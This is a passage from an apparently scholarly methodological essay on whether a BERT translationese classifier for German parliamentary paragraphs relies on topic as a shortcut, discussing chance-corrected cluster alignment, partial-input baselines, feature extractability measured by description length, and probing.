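The correction matters more when comparing clusterings. BERTopic's alignment of 0.62 is only 0.002 above the best LDA value, but chance could add up to 0.028 to the BERTopic figure and no more than 0.011 to the figure for LDA with 10 to 30 topics. The difference therefore doesn't show that BERTopic's clusters are better aligned. The lowest alignment in the study, about 0.55, would indicate a weak but real link to the label if there were 2 topics, but random labels would produce almost the same value with 500.

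A standard remedy is to assign the documents at random to clusters of the same sizes as the real ones, then subtract the random clusters' score from the real score. De Vries, Geva and Trotman (2012) tried this in *Document Clustering Evaluation* on entries to a competition for clustering 146,225 Wikipedia articles. One method, which produced a few huge clusters and many small ones, did very well on a measure of how closely the clusters kept together the articles relevant to a search, but after the subtraction it was no better than random.

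For the translationese data, the equivalent is to keep the topic clusters fixed, shuffle the O and T labels many times, and report the average alignment next to the real one. Researchers should shuffle the labels by whole speech, because paragraphs from the same speech share a label and probably a topic, so they aren't independent. If every speech supplied four paragraphs to the same cluster, the luck term would double, to about 0.056 with 207 clusters.

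Subtraction can also overcorrect. If every cluster of 204 paragraphs has a true label split of 62 to 38, chance rarely changes which label is in the majority, so it adds almost nothing to the 0.62. Chance adds the most in clusters whose true split is even. A cleaner method is to find each cluster's majority label on the training paragraphs and measure its accuracy on the test paragraphs. Random labels then score 0.5 on average regardless of the number of clusters, and the result can be compared directly with a classifier's test accuracy.

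### Why subtracting 0.62 from 0.92 doesn't work

Borah and colleagues borrow the idea of a floor from electronics, where the noise floor is the hum and hiss of a circuit when there is no signal. A baseline of 0.62 is sensible for weak classifiers, since a score of 0.60 could come entirely from topic. (It could also come from sentence length, so being below the floor isn't evidence of using topic.)

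The analogy doesn't justify dividing a BERT's accuracy of 0.92 by crediting topic with the first 0.62 and translationese with the remaining 0.30, and Borah and colleagues don't do this. Accuracies don't add up this way when two cues point to the same answer for most paragraphs. The ideal classifier with a graded target signal was right 62% of the time using topic alone, 90% using the target signal alone, and 90.4% using both. Topic therefore adds 12 points to the accuracy of guessing, but only 0.4 points to that of the target signal.

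The difference of 0.30 still gives a lower bound on how often the classifier is right where the cluster majority is wrong. If the classifier is right on 92% of paragraphs and the majority on 62%, this happens on at least 30% of all paragraphs. Paragraphs whose label is the minority one in their cluster make up 38% of the data. If the test set has the same alignment as the whole, the classifier gets at least 30/38, or 79%, of these conflicting paragraphs right, so it can't be relying mainly on the clusters.

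Beyond that, the two figures are consistent with very different accuracies on agreeing and conflicting paragraphs. Accuracy could be 100% on agreeing paragraphs and 79% on conflicting ones, which would suggest heavy use of topic. It could equally be 87% and 100%, or 92% on both.

Researchers have made similar subtractions in natural language inference. After finding that models could often guess the answer from the hypothesis, many dismissed the scores of models that read both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether this was fair. On a well-known dataset, a model given only the hypothesis scored 0.70, and one given both sentences scored 0.91. They collected examples that simple models had got right, mostly from cues in the hypothesis, and rewrote 300 premises by hand so that the correct answer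 changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before, which was now wrong.

The model trained on both sentences gave the new correct answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change. For the sixth, from "neither" to "follows", the figure was only 42%. So the model was using the premise to a large extent, which can't be inferred from 0.70 and 0.91. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because they show only that a model might be ignoring something essential.

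Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, extended the question to ten datasets and found more mixed results. They replaced one part of the input, such as the premise, with the same part of a randomly chosen example, and counted how often the model changed its answer. When a baseline model given only part of the input scored less than 10 points above guessing, the full models nearly always changed their answers after the swap. Higher baseline scores did not reliably predict how often the full models would do so. In one inference dataset, the baseline scored 20 to 30 points above guessing, and the full models changed their answers in only 47% to 82% of cases. In the reading comprehension datasets, the baseline scored 32 to 71 points above guessing, yet the full models changed their answers more than 95% of the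 time.

These results don't show that the translationese classifier avoids using topic as a shortcut. A model that reacts to the premise may still rely too much on the hypothesis, and Elazar and colleagues warn that a model could pass their test just by checking whether the two parts share words. Topic also isn't a separate part of the input that one can swap. But the results make it very doubtful that a baseline figure of 0.62 or 0.70 can measure how much a different model relies on the same information.

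### Traces of translation inside the clusters

The 0.62 may not be due to topic alone, although I have treated it that way so far. Borah and colleagues concede that some clusters may lean towards T because of verb forms that translators favour. LDA groups paragraphs by their words and cannot separate these forms from words about a subject.

An appendix to the study gives slight evidence that the clusters mix different kinds of word. The top words in BERTopic's cluster about Turkey include those for "Turkish", "Kurdish" and "human rights", but also "die" ("the") and "daß" ("that"). "Daß" was the standard spelling before the German spelling reform of the 1990s, so it may reflect when someone wrote the paragraph or who edited it. If the share of translations changed over those years, the spelling would be linked to the label even though it is neither a sign of topic nor a trace of translation.

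Luck and traces of translation inside the clusters raise the topic floor, and subject matter that the clusters miss lowers it, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how well topic predicts O and T.

Manual inspection could reduce the first problem, though Borah and colleagues expect it to be laborious. Because the corpus is multilingual, researchers could instead cluster the English versions of the same paragraphs, where these exist, and apply those clusters to the German. The German translators' choice of verb forms then couldn't affect the clusters. The English versions would also be translations, from German for O and from Spanish for T, so they would have their own traces of translation. But a lean towards O or T that remained in the English clusters would be more likely to come from topic.

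### What the topic classifier's accuracy depends on

Elazar and colleagues point out that a partial-input baseline is "a different model" from the one that reads the full input. Likewise, the topic classifier is a different model from the translationese classifier, and its accuracy depends on several choices unrelated to the translationese classifier.

Most importantly, the classifier had topic labels to learn from, and fine-tuning could change all of BERT's weights to fit them. The result therefore measures what BERT can learn when trained on topic. We would need separate measurements to find out how much topic information the pre-trained model already contained, or how much BERT contains after training on O and T.

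Accuracy also depends on the number and size of the clusters. With 20 LDA topics, BERT was about three times as accurate as always guessing the largest cluster, and with 10 it was about three and a half times as accurate. Because the baseline for BERTopic is impossible, its accuracy of 0.57 is hard to judge. For example, if the stray paragraphs counted as a cluster and made up a third of the data, always guessing that cluster would score 0.33.

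The topic models also add noise to the labels. When a paragraph is split almost evenly between two topics, the topic LDA assigns may be close to arbitrary. BERT cannot reliably predict that label, and a prediction counted as an error may be reasonable. Running LDA twice with different random seeds, matching the topics, and measuring how often the two runs agree would roughly estimate the highest accuracy BERT could reach.

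This kind of noise might explain why BERT did better with 30 topics than with 20. The confidence intervals (0.44 to 0.45 and 0.41 to 0.42) don't overlap, so the choice of test paragraphs probably didn't cause the difference, but a less stable set of 20 topics would produce one. BERTopic may have done well because it builds its clusters from the vectors of a model related to BERT, and this family of models already tends to keep those groups together.

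### From predicted topic to O and T

Suppose a classifier first identified a paragraph's topic as accurately as the topic classifier does, then answered with that cluster's majority label. How accurate would it be on O and T?

With 20 LDA topics, it would find the right topic 42% of the time. Its answer would then be right in about 62% of cases. In the other 58% it would look up the majority of the wrong cluster. If these errors carry no information about the label, the answer would be right half the time:

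$$0.42 \times 0.62 + 0.58 \times 0.50 \approx 0.55$$

In general the result is 0.5 + *a*(*A* − 0.5), where *a* is the accuracy on topics and *A* the alignment. Using 0.615 as a typical alignment for LDA with 10 to 30 topics, it gives:

| Clusters | Accuracy on topic | Resulting accuracy on O and T |
|---|---|---|
| LDA, 10 topics | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| LDA, 20 topics | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| LDA, 30 topics | 0.44 | 0.55 |
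| BERTopic, 207 topics | 0.57 | 0.57 |

So even a BERT trained on topic labels would be only 5 to 7 points more accurate than a coin toss at detecting translations this way. That accuracy is well below the topic floor, which assumes that every paragraph's cluster is known.

The weakest assumption is that BERT's wrong topics don't help predict the label. When BERT gets a topic wrong, it probably picks a related one, which may well lean toward the same label. If a wrong topic predicted the label as well as the right one, the result would go back up to about 0.62. It could go even higher, since BERT might misplace a farming paragraph in a Spanish-leaning cluster because the paragraph mentions Andalusia. The calculation also assumes that the topics BERT recognises best lean as strongly as the others, which nobody has checked.

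A model trained directly on O and T could do better than the two-step classifier for a similar reason. It only has to learn whether paragraphs on a subject are more often O or T, not which of the 20 topics each paragraph belongs to. Confusing two topics that are both mostly T therefore doesn't hurt its accuracy. It can also use details that no cluster captures, such as a single mention of Bilbao.

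The BERT classifier could just as easily do worse, because its training labels don't identify the topic. It has to learn which label each topic leans toward from labels that contradict that leaning 38% of the time, while traces of translation are a much more reliable way to lower the loss.

A more relevant test of learnability would train BERT to predict a cluster's leaning directly, with each paragraph labeled by the majority label of its cluster, whatever the paragraph's own label. In the two-step calculation, the right topic always gives the right leaning, and a wrong topic gives it half the time if the topics are evenly divided between the two sides, so 42% accuracy on topics amounts to 71% accuracy on the leaning. BERT might do much better than this if it were trained to predict the leaning itself.

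In this test, a perfect detector of translations that used no topic information would still predict the leaning correctly 62% of the time, because the two labels agree that often. To avoid this, researchers should first remove paragraphs at random from the majority side of each cluster until it has equal numbers of O and T. This would discard 24% of the data, and afterwards only topic could help BERT predict the leaning.

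### Controls for learnability

BERT can learn to predict a great many properties of a text. If it would have done equally well on any of them, its success with topic is no reason to suspect topic in particular. The sanity check therefore needs comparisons with labellings that are about as easy to learn as the topic clusters but unrelated to O and T. (Researchers who use probes have a similar device, which they call control tasks.)

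The topic clusters can supply such a labelling. There are more than 92,000 ways to divide 20 clusters into two groups of ten. Some will put most of the O-leaning clusters in one group and most of the T-leaning clusters in the other. Others will give each group nearly equal numbers of O and T. Researchers could train BERT on both kinds of division and pick two that it learns equally well, one related to the labels and one not. Both divisions would use the same clusters of the same paragraphs.

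Beyond the sanity check, this pair could also help show why the translationese classifier responds to topic. If it picked up topic because topic predicts O and T, it should respond more to the division that lines up with the labels. If it responds equally to both divisions, it may only be retaining topic information that BERT learned in pre-training.

The other control is a bag-of-words classifier, which receives only the count of each word in a paragraph. LDA also ignores word order, so this classifier has access to everything LDA used to form the clusters. If it matched BERT's 0.42 on the 20 topics, the sanity check would show only that a paragraph's topic can be predicted from its vocabulary, which is almost true by construction, and not that BERT is especially good at picking up patterns. If it reached 0.60, BERT would have missed available information. If it did much worse than BERT,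 there would be some reason to think that pre-training helps BERT recognise subject matter.

### What a failure would have shown

I argued above that a failure to learn topic would have been stronger evidence than the success was, but that is true only under some conditions. Suppose BERT had scored 0.13 on the 20 topics, no better than always guessing the largest cluster. The training settings might have been wrong, or the clusters might have been too noisy for any model to predict. A bag-of-words classifier would help to separate these explanations. If it also failed, the problem would probably be the clusters, and we would learn nothing about BERT. If it succeeded, and BERT still failed after the researchers had tried other settings, my argument would hold.

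Even then, the conclusion would apply only to those clusters. Feng and colleagues likewise argue that a low score from a partial-input baseline means that the model failed to find one particular pattern in the part of the input it could see, and that the dataset may still contain others that are easier to exploit. A BERT that couldn't distinguish the 20 LDA topics might still have learned to associate "Bilbao" with T.

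## When ease of learning predicts use

The topic classifier's success would be better evidence that BERT uses topic as a shortcut if models generally used the cues they can learn easily. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) found such a tendency in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They fine-tuned language models on data with two competing cues. How easily a model learned each cue separately partly predicted how much evidence it needed before it stopped using the wrong one.

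Lovering and colleagues wanted to explain why BERT, in natural language inference, often concludes that one sentence follows from another just because the two share their words. For example, it takes "the judge followed the lawyer" to follow from "the lawyer followed the judge". In the training data, 90% of the examples with this overlap had the label "follows", and the other 10% were counterexamples. A probe can also read who did what to whom from BERT's internal states with over 90% accuracy, so BERT had better information available. The researchers proposed that whether a model uses the better cue depends on how easy that cue is to extract compared with the weaker one, and on how many training examples show the weaker one failing.

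### Target features, spurious features and counterexamples

In their set-up, a text either has or lacks a target feature, whose presence completely determines the label. It also has or lacks a spurious feature, which usually accompanies the target feature in training. For O and T, the target feature would be the traces of translation, and a paragraph would have the spurious feature if most of its topic cluster is T. The last column below assumes an alignment of 0.62 for both labels.

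| Kind of text | Translationese equivalent | Share of paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | T paragraph in a mostly T cluster | 31% |
| Neither feature | O paragraph in a mostly O cluster | 31% |
| Spurious-only | O paragraph in a mostly T cluster | 19% |
| Target-only | T paragraph in a mostly O cluster | 19% |

Spurious-only examples have the spurious feature but carry the other label, so they are the evidence against relying on it. Lovering and colleagues varied the share of these examples in the training data from 0 to 50% and never trained on target-only examples. They measured use of the spurious feature by the errors on new spurious-only texts, because a model that relies on the feature gets these wrong.

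### Description length

Final accuracy is a poor measure of how easy a feature is to extract, because a model may reach the same accuracy after a hundred examples or a hundred thousand. Lovering and colleagues instead used minimum description length, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had introduced for probes.

Imagine that Alice has a set of texts with their labels, Bob has only the texts, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With two labels and no further knowledge, each one costs 1 bit. If they share a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, the cost falls to −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.15 for *p* = 0.9. Bob doesn't have a trained classifier at the start, so they build one as they go:

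1. Alice sends the first small block of labels at full price.
2. Alice and Bob each train a classifier on the labels sent so far. They use the same program and the same random seed, so they get the same classifier.
3. Alice uses it to encode the next, larger block.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

For *n* labels of *K* possible kinds, with blocks ending at *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S = *n*, the total is

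$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1},\dots,x_{t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the classifier trained on the first *t*ᵢ labels. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. A classifier that reaches *p* = 0.9 after 100 of them gives a total of 100 + 900 × 0.15 ≈ 237 bits. One that only gets there after 800 gives 800 + 200 × 0.15 ≈ 830 bits, although both end up equally good.

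Voita and Titov found a similar contrast in practice. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from just before BERT, to predict either a word's part of speech or a tag they had randomly assigned to each word. In one layer, the accuracies looked fairly close, at 97.5% for part of speech and 91.9% for the random tags, but the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits.

Their probes worked on frozen internal states. Lovering and colleagues froze nothing, and let training change the whole model when they measured a feature's description length. That is also how Borah and colleagues trained BERT on topics, so the sanity check comes close to measuring one of the two quantities in the theory. The other is the description length of the target feature. The ratio of the two is the target's relative extractability:

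$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{MDL}(\text{spurious})}{\text{MDL}(\text{target})}$$

It is above 1 when the target is the easier of the two to learn.

### Number sequences

Lovering and colleagues first tried artificial data, where they could control both features exactly. A small network read sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000 and sorted them into two classes. They ran the experiment with four different target features, but the spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, which had a description length of about 0.4 kilobits.

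| Target feature | Description length of the target (kilobits) |
|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.29 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 176 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 |

When the target was the number 1, which is about as easy to detect as the number 2, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were spurious-only. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training examples were spurious-only.

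The gap between easy and hard targets is very large, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one feature is only two or three times harder to learn than another. The largest values are also unreliable, because two figures in the table exceed the 200 kilobits it would take to send all 200,000 labels without any learning. Lovering and colleagues explain that the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes on the next ones.

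### Twenty sets of English sentences

In the second experiment, pre-trained models had to separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences generated from templates. One rule was that words like "ever" need a negation in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't. The spurious feature in this case was a negation anywhere in the sentence. Other spurious features were sentence length, tense, and whether nouns were singular.

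Combining three grammatical rules with various spurious features gave 20 datasets. Each began with 2,000 examples, half with both features and half with neither, and the researchers then added spurious-only examples at different rates. For each dataset and model they recorded the lowest rate at which the model got almost everything right (an F-score above 0.99). They then computed the rank correlation between this rate and the description lengths:

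| Model | Target's description length alone | Spurious feature's description length alone | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |

The first four are pre-trained language models, and the last is an older kind of network that starts with pre-trained vectors for single words. A negative value in the last column means models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was relatively easy. The relationship is strongest for BERT, the model in the translationese study.

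The middle column gives some support to the sanity check, which measured only the spurious feature. For BERT, the difficulty of learning that feature predicted the outcome almost as well as the ratio did. With an alternative measure based on the validation loss, the two correlations were −0.62 and −0.64.

But this may have worked only because the targets were all about equally hard to learn. BERT's description lengths ran from 93 to 443 bits for the targets and from 12 to 3,421 bits for the spurious features, so most of the variation in the ratio came from the spurious features. Traces of professional translation could be much harder to learn than a rule about "ever", in which case we could infer little about the ratio from how easily BERT learns topic.

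Some models ignored the spurious feature even when it accompanied the target in every training example. This happened when the target was easier to extract. A model can therefore ignore a cue that it could learn and that predicts every training label. If BERT can extract the traces of translation easily enough, it could ignore topic too.

Lovering and colleagues add that they haven't shown that extractability causes use. Features that are easy to extract may also differ from others in some other way, which could explain why models use them. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task first, to make one feature easier to extract, and then fine-tuning it on the main task. Researchers could run this test with the topic classifier by replacing its output layer and fine-tuning it on O and T. For comparison, they could do the same with a BERT that had first learned an equally learnable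 property unrelated to the labels. If the BERT that had learned topic then used topic more than the other did, extractability would probably be a cause.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs instead of giving it correct answers, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the pattern holds there too. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews and rewarded positive continuations when a target feature was present and negative continuations when it was absent. In one task, the target feature was the opening phrase "film review" instead of "movie review", and the spurious feature was an "A" before the phrase.

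Across six tasks, relative extractability ran from 0.19 to 5.64. In the three tasks where the target was the easier feature, GPT-2 earned high rewards on spurious-only prompts without any counterexamples in training. Where the target was harder, it needed them:

| Relative extractability of the target | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1% |
| 0.57 | 5% |
| 0.19 | 50% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. At that rate, rewards on prompts with both features dropped sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative continuations regardless of the prompt. Doing so earns a high reward on spurious-only prompts even if the model hasn't learned the target. Results on target-only prompts were mixed in several other tasks, so a model that has stopped using the spurious feature hasn't necessarily learned the target. Cruz and colleagues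 also left out runs in which GPT-2 did badly on prompts with neither feature. They regard this as normal practice, but it makes the trend look cleaner.

### When both cues are unreliable

In all these experiments the target feature always predicts the correct label. The work of Hermann and colleagues is a better match for the traces of translation, which don't always predict it. They separate a cue's predictivity, how often it points to the correct label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In their artificial data, the main cue pointed to the correct label 90% of the time and the shortcut between 50% and 90% of the time. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its size in the input.

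This amplification led networks to rely more on the easy cue than on the more reliable one. The bias was almost absent in linear networks, appeared with a single nonlinear hidden layer, and grew as the researchers added layers.

The effect also appeared in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network to distinguish water birds from land birds. The bird itself indicated the right answer 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, the network's accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background matched and fell steeply on pictures where they didn't. An ideal classifier's accuracy would have changed much less. Making the birds larger or blanking out parts of the background reduced the background's influence, although neither change made it less predictive.

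Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for how predictivity and availability trade off, using an approximation to a very wide network with one hidden layer. Each cue is a normally distributed score with mean ±*μ*, like the graded target signal in the earlier example. If *a* is the cue's amplification, the network is more sensitive to topic than to the target signal when

$$a_{\text{topic}}\,\mu_{\text{topic}} > a_{\text{target}}\,\mu_{\text{target}}$$

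A cue that is right 62% of the time has *μ* ≈ 0.31, and one that is right 90% of the time has *μ* ≈ 1.28. Topic would therefore have to be about 4.2 times as available as the traces of translation to become the main cue.

A theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) leads to a similar figure. With *β* for the strength of each feature and *α* for the share of training examples in which the spurious one points to the correct label, a network learns the spurious feature faster at the start of training if

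$$\beta_{\text{spurious}}\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_{\text{target}}$$

For *α* = 0.62 the factor in brackets is 0.24, so topic would again have to be about 4.2 times as strong. The two results agree partly by chance, because this formula doesn't account for an unreliable target. The values of *a* and *β* aren't known for BERT reading German paragraphs, but a factor of four isn't implausible for a place name compared with a slightly unusual choice of verb form. The conditions also concern which cue dominates or comes first, so topic could fall well short of both and still change some decisions.

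Other studies broadly agree that a model's use of a spurious feature depends jointly on how easy the feature is to learn and how strongly it correlates with the label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) derives a similar dependence for regression models. In the experiments of *Complexity Matters* (2024), models learned the real feature more slowly when the spurious one was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) treats spurious features as harmless if they are no easier to learn than the target, whereas *Complexity Matters* found that performance still suffered when the spurious feature was nearly as complex as the real one.

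The design of the network also matters. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports experiments on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. Standard networks relied mostly on the digit, which is simpler, but changing only the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, could shift their reliance towards either the digit or the photograph. Pre-training may matter too. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that learning to fill in blanked-out words, as BERT does, makes a model less prone to rely on single spurious words. If so, BERT should depend less on names like "Bilbao" than a network trained from scratch would.

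### When topic is worth learning

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict how the amount of training data affects which cue a network uses. They treat a network as if it chose the shortest total description of its training labels:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{bits to describe the rule} + N \times \text{average bits per label when using the rule}$$

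When *N*, the number of training examples, is small, a simple but unreliable rule has the advantage over a complicated one. As *N* grows, the complicated rule's better predictions can outweigh its complexity.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. Colour was an easy but unreliable cue, and a set of small watermarks was a reliable one that was harder to learn. They used the description lengths to predict how much data a network would need before it switched from one cue to another. The predicted and observed amounts correlated at 0.976 across their configurations. More data moved networks from colour to the shape of the digit, but it also moved them from shape to the watermarks, a cue that might not hold in other data. A larger corpus of translations could likewise make BERT use topic more.

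The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the translationese classifier gains from using topic. In the earlier example with a yes-or-no target signal, using topic lowered the average loss by about 0.01, or 0.015 bits per paragraph. Over 30,000 training paragraphs, about 70% of the corpus, this adds up to about 450 bits. A learner that behaved as Marty and colleagues assume would use topic if adding it to its rule took fewer than 450 bits. With 3,000 paragraphs, the limit would be 45 bits.

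The spurious features in the grammar experiment took BERT between 12 and 3,421 bits to learn, so topic could fall on either side of the limit. A few Spanish place names probably take few bits to learn, while a full division into 20 subjects may take many. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the theory assumes that a network uses one cue at a time. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a network may blend several partly reliable cues.

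### Measuring the missing half

The sanity check produced final accuracies for topic. To apply the theory, researchers would also need BERT's learning curves for topic and for the traces of translation. Each curve requires only a series of short fine-tuning runs on growing portions of the data.

To measure how easily BERT learns topic, they could train it to predict each cluster's leaning, as suggested earlier, but only on German originals. None of these paragraphs is a translation, so the target signal can't help. Lovering and colleagues measured their spurious features the same way, by separating examples with only the spurious feature from examples with neither feature.

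The data for measuring how easily BERT learns the traces of translation should not let it use topic to tell O from T. Marty and colleagues isolate a feature by shuffling all the others, but nobody can shuffle the topics of real speeches. The closest substitute is topic-balanced data, in which each cluster contains equal numbers of O and T. BERT would then learn to tell O from T on growing portions of this data, with the same numbers of paragraphs as in the topic measurement.

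The two description lengths aren't directly comparable, because noise inflates both. If the traces of translation identify the label 90% of the time, even a fully trained classifier needs about 0.47 bits per label, or 4,700 bits for 10,000 paragraphs, however quickly it learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes subtracting the number of bits that the final model would need for the same labels. This leaves the extra bits needed because the classifier was still learning, which researchers could compare for topic and for the traces of translation.

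Balancing the clusters wouldn't remove every topic cue, because O and T can still differ in subject within a cluster, as in the regional-funding example. BERT could use these differences to predict the labels, and the traces of translation would then look easier to learn than they are. Balancing the place names as well would reduce this error, but it would mean discarding more paragraphs.

The traces may be hard to learn. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* used classifiers with hand-built linguistic features, which had F1 scores of only about 60% on short segments, where guessing gives 50%, and 74% to 84% on whole documents. The traces are faint in any one sentence and become clearer over a longer text, whereas one mention of Bilbao is enough to suggest a Spanish speaker. However, these scores don't measure how hard the traces are for BERT to learn, because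 the paper left out some useful features and BERT may find traces that linguists haven't listed.

### Where the theory fits badly

Even with both measurements, the results of Lovering and colleagues wouldn't transfer directly. Their target feature predicts the label perfectly, so a model that has learned it gains nothing from the spurious feature, and any remaining use of the spurious feature is a mistake. With O and T, an ideal classifier still uses topic when the traces of translation are weak. BERT also doesn't reach the point where a model gets almost everything right, since its accuracy on these paragraphs is about 92%.

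About 19% of the paragraphs are O in a mostly T cluster, far more than the 1% or 5% that was enough in two of the reinforcement-learning tasks. Another 19% are T in a mostly O cluster, a kind of counterexample that Lovering and colleagues left out of training. By their account this is a lot of evidence against topic, which fits the earlier conclusion that BERT can't be relying mainly on the clusters. But these counterexamples only make topic a weak cue, whereas those in the grammar experiment made the spurious feature useless to any model that had learned the target.

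The theory also deals with only one spurious feature, but the parliamentary data has many. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* describes a case in which a measure of availability failed to detect one shortcut because the network had learned another sooner. Place names, party business and the year of a debate could all compete in this way. Lovering and colleagues allow a single feature to consist of several words, so researchers could treat a list of Spanish place names as one feature and measure it separately. Its description length might be a small fraction of that for the 20 clusters.

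## Whether the finished classifier encodes topic, and whether removing it matters

The topic classifier's accuracy and the description lengths both concern what BERT can learn. To find out what the translationese classifier learned, researchers can train a probe to test whether its internal states encode topic, then remove topic from those states and check whether its O and T answers change. Borah and colleagues did neither in their sanity check.

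### Reading topic from the frozen classifier

Researchers freeze the weights of the finished translationese classifier, run each paragraph through it, and store the vector of 768 numbers that BERT computes for the start marker, because the output layer receives nothing else. They then train a probe, for example a single linear layer, to predict the topic cluster from the stored vector, and test it on paragraphs from other speeches. Training the topic classifier could adjust all of BERT's weights, but a linear probe for 20 clusters has only about 15,000 weights of its own and can use only the information left in the vector after training on O and T.

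The choice of paragraphs for the probe matters more than it might seem. Topic and label are correlated in the corpus, and the vector certainly contains the classifier's verdict on the label. Suppose it contained nothing else, and the probe had to predict whether a paragraph's cluster is mostly O or mostly T. The probe could simply repeat the verdict. If the classifier is right 92% of the time, on agreeing and conflicting paragraphs alike, the probe would score

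$$0.92 \times 0.62 + 0.08 \times 0.38 \approx 0.60$$

without any topic information in the vector. Training and testing the probe on topic-balanced paragraphs, with equal numbers of O and T in each cluster, would bring this score down to 0.50. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, took the same precaution when they probed BERT for two grammatical properties. They discarded sentences until the two properties were statistically independent, so that a probe for one couldn't profit from the other.

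Even a clean probe score means little by itself, because pre-trained BERT already encodes a lot about which words go together. The same probe should therefore also be run on BERT before fine-tuning. If it finds topic equally well there, the translationese classifier may just have kept topic information from pre-training. BERT's start-marker vector served a different task in pre-training (judging whether one passage followed another), so topic might become easier to read from that vector only because fine-tuning moved information into it from the word vectors. Probing the average of the word vectors as well would show whether this happened.

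A more informative comparison is with a translationese classifier trained on topic-balanced data. If the ordinary classifier encodes topic more strongly than this one, the correlation between topic and label in its training data is probably the reason. Balancing discards 24% of the paragraphs, so the ordinary classifier should also train on a random 76% of the data. Both classifiers need several runs with different random seeds, because fine-tuning twice on identical data can give different results.

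A probe can also succeed through its own learning rather than because the vector encodes topic clearly. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. A control task assigns each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, as Truong (2026) describes in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so Hewitt and Liang subtract its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real property. Voita and Titov's random tags were a control task of this sort, and the difference in accuracy there was under six points.

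Topic is a property of a whole paragraph, so researchers would need to adapt the control. They could assign each opening word a random cluster number, so that all paragraphs beginning with "Wir" count as cluster 14, for example. If the probe did nearly as well on these numbers as on the real topics, they should use a smaller probe. If it did much worse on the random numbers, topic would be easy to read from the vector, but the output layer might still not use it.

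### Networks that encode what they had no reason to learn

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes a property only if the property helps with its task. They extracted three smaller datasets from MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset with about 393,000 training examples. Each kept one property constant, so that property couldn't help the network tell the answers apart. The main verb was always in the past tense in one dataset, the subject was always singular in another, and the object was always singular in the third.

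They trained four simple networks on each dataset. One added up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The other three were LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word, and each condensed the result into one vector in a different way. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of the ordinary data. They then froze the networks and trained a probe with 200 hidden units on sentences in which the property did vary. The words carrying the property, such as the main verbs, were different in the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

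| Network | Tense: ordinary data / never varied | Subject number: ordinary / never varied | Object number: ordinary / never varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| LSTM, average | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

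The probe's accuracy was between 72% and 83% when the property had never varied in training, at most 2.6 points below its accuracy for ordinary data. The datasets probably weren't perfectly uniform, because the automatic rules that sorted the sentences agreed with the standard labels only 88% to 89% of the time. But a few stray present-tense sentences could hardly bring the results this close to those for ordinary data.

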